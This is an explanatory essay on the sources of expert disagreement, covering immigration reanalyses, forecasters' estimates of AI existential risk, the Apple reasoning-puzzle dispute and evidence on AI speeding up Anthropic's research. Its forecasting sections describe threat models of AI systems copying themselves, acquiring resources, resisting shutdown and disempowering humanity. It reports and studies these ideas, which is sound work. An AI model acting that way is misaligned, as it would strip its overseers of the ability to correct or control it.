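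In a blind analysis, researchers choose their methods before they see the real result. A colleague might shuffle the immigration figures between countries and restore them only when the code is final. This deals with lopsided scrutiny. An analyst who can't see whether the estimate is negative has to decide whether differences between countries are a problem without knowing which side the decision will help. She also has to look for coding mistakes without a surprising result to prompt her. (Several teams in the immigration study changed their results after the organisers found mistakes in their code.) Blinding can't stop her from favouring a method she expects to give a welcome answer, or from reading too much into the answer once she sees it.

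Researchers can also report the results of every reasonable model, which is called multiverse analysis. This helps readers tell whether a published estimate is typical or the most extreme of a thousand. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that another analysis of the data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. By their count, 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration were among the most extreme 5% of possible results. That figure depends on whether the agents try the same range of methods that a fair-minded researcher would.

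Whoever runs a multiverse analysis must also decide which models are reasonable, and the 883 versions and the 84 show how much can depend on that decision. The analysis can also miss choices that person never thought of. When Breznau and his colleagues simulated 2,304 models, 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in results, far more than they could explain among the real teams.

Engzell's criticism suggests a simpler step, stating exactly what quantity the analysis should estimate. That would have separated the analyst who compared countries from the one who compared changes. Breznau and Rinke agree that this might help but say nobody yet knows how much. Early evidence from AI agents is mixed at best. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents given a precise target still produced a wide range of defensible analyses, and Miao and colleagues found that specifying the target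 left a similar gap between agents with opposite views.

In City Journal, Borjas and Breznau recommend combining the work of many teams. This averages out the teams' idiosyncratic choices but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Half of the researchers in this study wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones, so if politics affected the estimates, the average would still lean towards the more common view.

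## Forecasters who could not agree about AI catastrophe

The teams that studied immigration had survey data to analyse, but nobody has data on how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation. People who estimate the chance have to rely on arguments, comparisons with other events and their general sense of how the world works. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) estimated risks of this kind. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments.

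In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration between 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The researchers who ran the study picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

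Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers thought the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

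Under this strict definition, a permanent AI takeover that left a few hundred million people alive in a working economy would not count. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the sceptics.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
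|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small shift had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their estimates, and four lowered them.

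Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things over the longer term, or disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

### Whether they had understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months spent on a dozen questions was too little time to absorb them. The 2023 project gave participants a better chance to do so. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for the source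 of their disagreement.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theory. The concerned group gave much the same list when asked for the sceptics' best arguments.

The sceptics also understood the concerned group's arguments well. They knew that the group considered alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless. They could also explain "instrumental convergence", the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.

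Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one place and "strong evidence" in another. Moderate seems right, because the researchers themselves judged how similar the lists were, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A person can also recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But it would be hard to maintain that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case.

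Exposure to the subject may matter more for newcomers than for the forecasters, who had long been familiar with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a single book talk on 11 March 2026. It examines how people's views of the risk shifted after the event and whether the shift depended on their prior familiarity with the topic. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening among people who take the subject seriously.

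### Scoring a crux

If the two groups understood each other, they may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, the groups and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The researchers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They then asked participants how likely a "yes" was for each question and how it would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

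Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She finds a question that she thinks has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. These figures have to average out to her present estimate, and they do:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Rosenberg and colleagues score the question by how much the answer would improve her forecast. They use a logarithmic scale because they think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If her estimate moves from p to q, the improvement she should expect is

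q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With base-10 logarithms, this comes to about 0.054 for a "yes" and 0.0025 for a "no". Weighting these by their chances of 20% and 80% gives the question a value of about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to her on the same scale, so the question is worth about 5% of that.

That result was typical. For at least half the concerned participants, some question on the list was worth 5% or more of the value of knowing the outcome for certain. For at least half the sceptics, some question was worth nearly 10%. It is hard to say whether these figures are high, because nobody had scored questions about AI this way before.

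### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

Two people can each learn something from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. The researchers therefore also calculated how much answering each question would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question was about METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". This was the most useful question for 49 of the pairs. The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom the question's effect was closest to the median, under the researchers' pseudonyms for them.

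| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap grows if the answer is "yes" and shrinks if it is "no". Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a "yes" and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. (Simply averaging the two gaps gives about 21.7. The lower figure seems to come from the logarithmic scale.)

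The small size of this effect isn't very surprising. Yael can't expect the answer to lower her estimate on average, for the same reason that Ann couldn't expect the commentator to make her surer, and Blake can't expect it to raise his. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", the average gap in percentage points would therefore not change. It shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does, so the combined chance of a "yes" is lower than hers and a "no", which would reassure her, gets more weight.

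A question brings people closer in this way when they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. Another pair, Flint and Riley, put that chance at 1% and 55%. By the researchers' measure, the same question would reduce their disagreement by about 23%.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1%. Other things could also happen in the seventy years after 2030.

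### Evidence that each side would read differently

Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate on learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that the US government had required developers to test AI systems before release.

Of the questions that would be settled before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. If the researchers did say so, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said their own estimates would not change.

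This could be deference to one's own group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason. Either way, the two sides resemble Ann and Ben, who disagreed about whether the commentator was sound. One sceptic, Gus, said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.

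Participants also disagreed about what an event would mean, sometimes within the same group. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten people said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Like the two doctors reading a cholesterol test, they needed a view on another question before they could interpret the result, in this case whether powerful AI can be controlled.

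A prior story can also change what people imagine when they read the question. If told that an AI system had resisted shutdown, a concerned forecaster might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that only technically met the question's wording. They could then report very different reactions to a "yes", even if they would react alike to the actual event.

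People may also not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much, but during the same two months growing political attention to AI led some of them to lower their estimates, in one case from 60% to 30%. Participants also considered a scenario with two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on almost the same question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Most of the rankings of cruxes are also too uncertain to rely on, because the study had only 22 participants.

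### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the longer term. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes within a thousand years: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

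| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

On these figures, the concerned group sees a 40% chance of something terrible and the sceptics see a 30% chance. They disagree mostly about the timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450, though three sceptics said it would never happen.

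The sceptics expected such a long delay after AI could do most mental work because the last few tasks might be hard to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. People might also decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

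The two groups agreed less than the totals suggest, because they were partly worried about different things. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI and make life much worse by 2100, at 4% against 2%. Most evidence about the accuracy of human forecasts also comes from questions that resolve within two years, so a forecast for the year 3023 may reflect little more than the forecaster's ignorance.

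### Slow change and displaced species

Two general stories about how the world works lay behind many of these forecasts. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, people respond to dangers as they appear, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world.

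Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone within a lifetime, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something much cleverer than themselves. Their different stories therefore gave them different priors before they had looked at any particular AI system.

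Neither comparison is conclusive. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to develop and install them, and sufficiently capable AI might do some of that work itself. Unlike the people developing AI, the mammals had no hand in designing humans. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every one. The concerned group replied that an AI system might kill people without wanting them dead, by using up the resources they depend on while pursuing some other goal, much as humans have destroyed the habitats of animals they had nothing against.

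The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics thought a chain of theoretical steps, however reasonable each one looked, was a poor guide to a complicated world. They wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous first. The concerned group replied that past frequencies don't help much with an event that has never happened, so people have to reason about how it would happen. Both sides knew their preferred method had failed before. Concerned participants could name technologies that never caused the upheavals people had predicted, and sceptics accepted that major changes are sometimes fast.

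Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people preferred one method to the other. They noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, and wondered whether personality played a part, but their impression of 22 people is weak evidence. The researchers did not measure what anyone wanted to be true, so the study can't show whether motivated reasoning affected either side.

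### Multiplying towards safety or disaster

A concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics tended to list the events that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success". The concerned group tended to do the same with the events that must all happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure".

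Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% and Nate Soares's of more than 90% came from these two layouts. Carlsmith published his in a report in April 2021. He estimated the probability of each of his six conditions for disaster by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at an affordable cost | 65% |
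| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Modest disagreements about the individual figures can change the product substantially. Someone who put each of the first five figures ten percentage points higher would get 12%. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to above 10% by May 2022.

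In 2022, Soares started instead from what a good outcome requires. He argued that the world must be in a state that allows people to use AI for good, researchers must solve enough of the alignment problem, and the organisation that builds the AI must function well enough to use their solution. In his view, disaster follows if any one of these conditions fails.

The two estimates don't cover quite the same event. Soares assumed that human-level AI would arrive soon, while Carlsmith allowed for the possibility that nobody would build such systems by 2070. But if Carlsmith's first condition is met, his other figures still give only about 8%, so this difference explains little of the gap.

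To see how much the layout can matter, suppose a forecaster with no strong views gives the same probability to every step in a list of six.

| Probability of each step | Chance of disaster if disaster needs all six steps | Chance of disaster if survival needs all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 70% | 12% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |

If a forecaster gives each step a 70% chance, she will find disaster unlikely when she lists the steps required for it, and very likely when she lists the steps required to avoid it. Multiplying several such probabilities gives a small number, so whichever outcome she puts at the end of the chain will look improbable.

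Changing the layout should not change the answer, because the chances of disaster and survival have to add up to 100%. A forecaster can check her estimates by filling in both lists. If she gets 12% for disaster from one and 12% for survival from the other, she has left 76% unaccounted for, and at least one list must be wrong.

A common mistake is to treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened. The chance of both is 45%, but a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. This can distort either list. If people are careless enough to build misaligned AI, they may also be careless about containing it, and those competent enough to solve alignment are probably more likely to use the solution well.

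The other mistake is to leave out alternatives. A list of steps to disaster usually describes one route, and there may be others. A list of conditions for survival may include one that isn't necessary. For example, people might survive a misaligned AI system if it had no reason to harm them. Filling in both lists forces a forecaster to work through the story she wouldn't have chosen, though it won't settle which story is right.

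### Arguments on a podcast

The collaboration took months and gathered the views of 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast and break each argument into its premises. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including those of guests who had never met, and identified where each pair conflicted.

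On existential risk, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs reached conclusions that contradicted each other. The table compares the premises in these arguments with the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
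| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(The remaining few per cent concern definitions.)

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have a typical disagreement about AI catastrophe. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will develop defences along the way, much as they built spam filters. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because the system's makers would have to keep extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

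Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 collaboration also found little moral conflict. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for probabilities and gave them little occasion to disagree about values. But some participants' comments do fit that finding. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

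The low share for current facts warrants more caution. The models counted a disagreement only when two speakers made incompatible claims about the same thing. If an optimist mentions only AI's successes and a pessimist mentions only its failures, both may be accurate and the count will show no factual dispute, even though each has selected the evidence that suits their story. The method also gives trivial and decisive contradictions the same weight.

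The models also had to supply premises that speakers left unstated. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding which of its disagreements underlies the others. One host chose the guests, and they may argue more about mechanisms and less about values than the public does.

### What events can settle

Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from the study which group was closer to it. But we can check some of their shorter-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters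 by ten years and the experts by five.

That gives the sceptics some reason to doubt their story about slow change. But it is only one question, and in 2023 the sceptics did not always expect less of AI than the concerned group did. They gave a median 20% chance that AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%. They were also slightly more confident that AI would write long programs reliably. Many of them doubted that a capable system would want to harm people or manage to kill everyone, and a mathematics medal is poor evidence on either point.

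The METR question is closer to the dispute, but an alarming incident won't necessarily settle it. An evaluator has to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, based on real conditions or tests that closely resemble them. A model that broke out of a test environment would qualify only if it could also gather resources and resist shutdown.

Even a clear answer would leave most of the disagreement in place. If evaluators reach that conclusion by the end of 2030, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, partly because some of its members would take the discovery as a sign that safety testing was working. If evaluators don't reach it, the medians would be about 0.1% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

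## Two AI findings read in opposite ways

The forecasters disagreed about an event that has never happened, so they had little data to settle the argument. Researchers can measure what today's AI systems do, but they have disagreed almost as sharply about what the measurements mean. One dispute began in June 2025, when a team at Apple tested language models on puzzles. Another, from September 2026, is about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

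### Puzzles that grew

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one
- River Crossing: get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor among other agents unless his own is there
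- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a line that has one empty space
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern

A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

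Ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were far below their length limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method to follow.

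Shojaee and her colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, also thought the results exposed a basic limit. He had argued for more than two decades that neural networks are bad at applying abstract rules, and the Apple paper cites his book on the subject.

### A fault in the test

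Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the fault lay mainly in the experiment. His best point was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people. The Apple team had given models zero for failing to solve these versions.

He also argued that the models ran out of room to write their Tower of Hanoi solutions. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always got it right, though he admitted he had run few trials.

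The length limit can't explain why models failed at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where models failed, because it assumed that they wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. Commenters pointed out that the models didn't do this, and he corrected the limit to 12 or 13 disks. He kept his conclusion, but now argued that the models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

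This looks a little like the experiments in which people kept a belief after losing the evidence for it. But Lawsen's other evidence, his test with programs, didn't depend on the mistaken calculation.

### A steady rate of mistakes

Some of the collapse may come from simple arithmetic. With ten disks, one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often made its first mistake around move 100. Suppose a model gets 1% of moves wrong, however many disks there are.

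| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was just as good at each move as before. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

However, the real models didn't make mistakes at a steady rate. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but with 12 it made its first mistake before move 50. Models also choose their words partly at random, which might cause slips. When the Apple team removed this randomness from another model, DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed one disk sooner.

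### What later tests found

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also showed that models made mistakes long before they ran out of space for their output. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40. A model that understood the pattern but stopped writing early would have produced a short but correct list of moves.

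*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached the limit, so length was not the main problem. Letting a model make one move at a time and see the result didn't prevent the collapse either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models still struggled at about eight disks when they gave their answers a few steps at a time.

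That paper also confirmed that the Apple team had tested impossible River Crossing puzzles. On solvable puzzles, models got more than 100 pairs across, but puzzles that large are solvable only with a boat that holds at least four people, and then a simple routine is enough. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, with nobody ever separated from their own agent. The Apple team's puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two takes only 11 moves but needs more planning, and the models mostly failed it.

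So Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the longest lists, and the Apple team was right that models made mistakes well before they ran out of output tokens. Neither result shows that the limit on the models' reasoning is fundamental.

| Observation | Read as a basic limit | Read as a fault in the test | What the difference depends on | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks | They can't carry out a long procedure | They stop because the answer is too long | Whether the answers are wrong or only unfinished | Where the first wrong move comes (it came early, which favours a limit) |
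| Models score zero on River Crossing with six or more pairs | They can't plan | Nobody could solve these puzzles | Whether a solution exists | A proof (none exists with a boat for three, which favours a fault) |
| Models write a correct program but can't list the moves | They remember well-known code | They understand the solution | Whether writing a rule shows that one can follow it | Programs for puzzles that have no published solution |

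Newer models have made the broadest version of the Apple team's conclusion harder to defend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. The models can write and run programs as they work, so their success doesn't show that they could list 1,023 moves unaided.

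Everyone in this dispute had some reason to like their own conclusion. Apple was behind its rivals in AI, and Marcus had been predicting a limit like this for years. Lawsen said that Claude Opus, which is from the same family as one of the models Apple had tested, wrote most of his reply. But some of the puzzles were impossible to solve, regardless of who noticed it.

The evidence of uneven standards is slightly stronger. Lawsen criticised the Apple team's experimental design but relied on few trials himself, and the Apple team said only that large River Crossing puzzles were "less suitable" for testing planning. Both sides, though, published corrections that hurt their case, which people who are only defending a position tend not to do.

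### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was doing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task when it did most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. It led or "collaborated" (did large parts under close direction) on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

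Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that month that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the essay also called for regulation and a slowdown. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that AI had become more capable but wasn't improving any faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

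These claims conflict less than they seem, partly because people use "self-improvement" to mean different things. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". Amodei could agree with that and still say the process was starting.

The index also measures something different from what Naam was talking about. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some test, both before and after AI takes over a quarter of the research. AI is doing far more of the work, but progress is no faster. This could happen if people spent the time they saved on checking the AI's work, or if improvements were becoming harder to find.

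Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the other tasks could increase the speedup, so the index is compatible with almost any rate of progress.

Anthropic's output of code is also hard to interpret. Each engineer added roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this increase to estimate how much faster the company's research had become, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can replace some of that other work with more code, or that much of the new code has little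 value.

### When progress would feed itself

AI could speed up research for a while without the process sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. In their model this happens when

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

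They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the last term at 6.5. The middle term then has to be at least 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers wasn't clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which is what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. At that rate, one extra point leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. At 15%, each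 point would lead to about one more.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put AI further below the threshold. But they also think the effect is growing, so an average over the past two years may understate what the newest models do. They say a shortage of either computing power or easy improvements could slow progress.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the figure they chose for algorithmic progress, and as with the immigration data, a different defensible choice can change the answer. They used a 2024 estimate of a threefold improvement each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%.

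### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The newest evidence came from METR, an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason.

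According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR's main estimate counts against Naam's claim that the rate had not changed, at least at Anthropic. But he may have read the public evidence correctly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says people who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Scores for unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain.

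The finding is more consistent with Anthropic's system card than it first appears. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The overall pace could therefore have roughly doubled even if AI's contribution alone was too small to double it.

Mowshowitz had expected fast progress and changed his view only a little. He says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The people who were most surprised changed their minds most, which makes sense. METR's estimate is also slightly more credible because its team doesn't seem to have expected that result.

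Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures accurately measured research effort, the effect of AI would be above the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues expect research to speed up less than individual tasks do.

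| Observation | Read as self-improvement starting | Read as no such change, or not yet | What the difference depends on | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of the work, up from under 1% | AI is taking over its own development | AI does more of the work, but progress is no faster | Whether those tasks had been holding research back | The rate of progress with staff and computing power held constant |
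| Anthropic's scores rise 1.9 times as fast | AI has made research faster | Benchmarks exaggerate the change, or it had other causes | Whether the scores reflect real ability | New tests of the unreleased models, run by outsiders |
| Each point adds about 9% to research effort | The effect is growing and will pass 15% | The gains die away | Whether the newest models resemble the average of the past two years | A trial that randomly gives researchers older or newer models |

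Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for those who saw it. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have helped other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

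### Interests and standards

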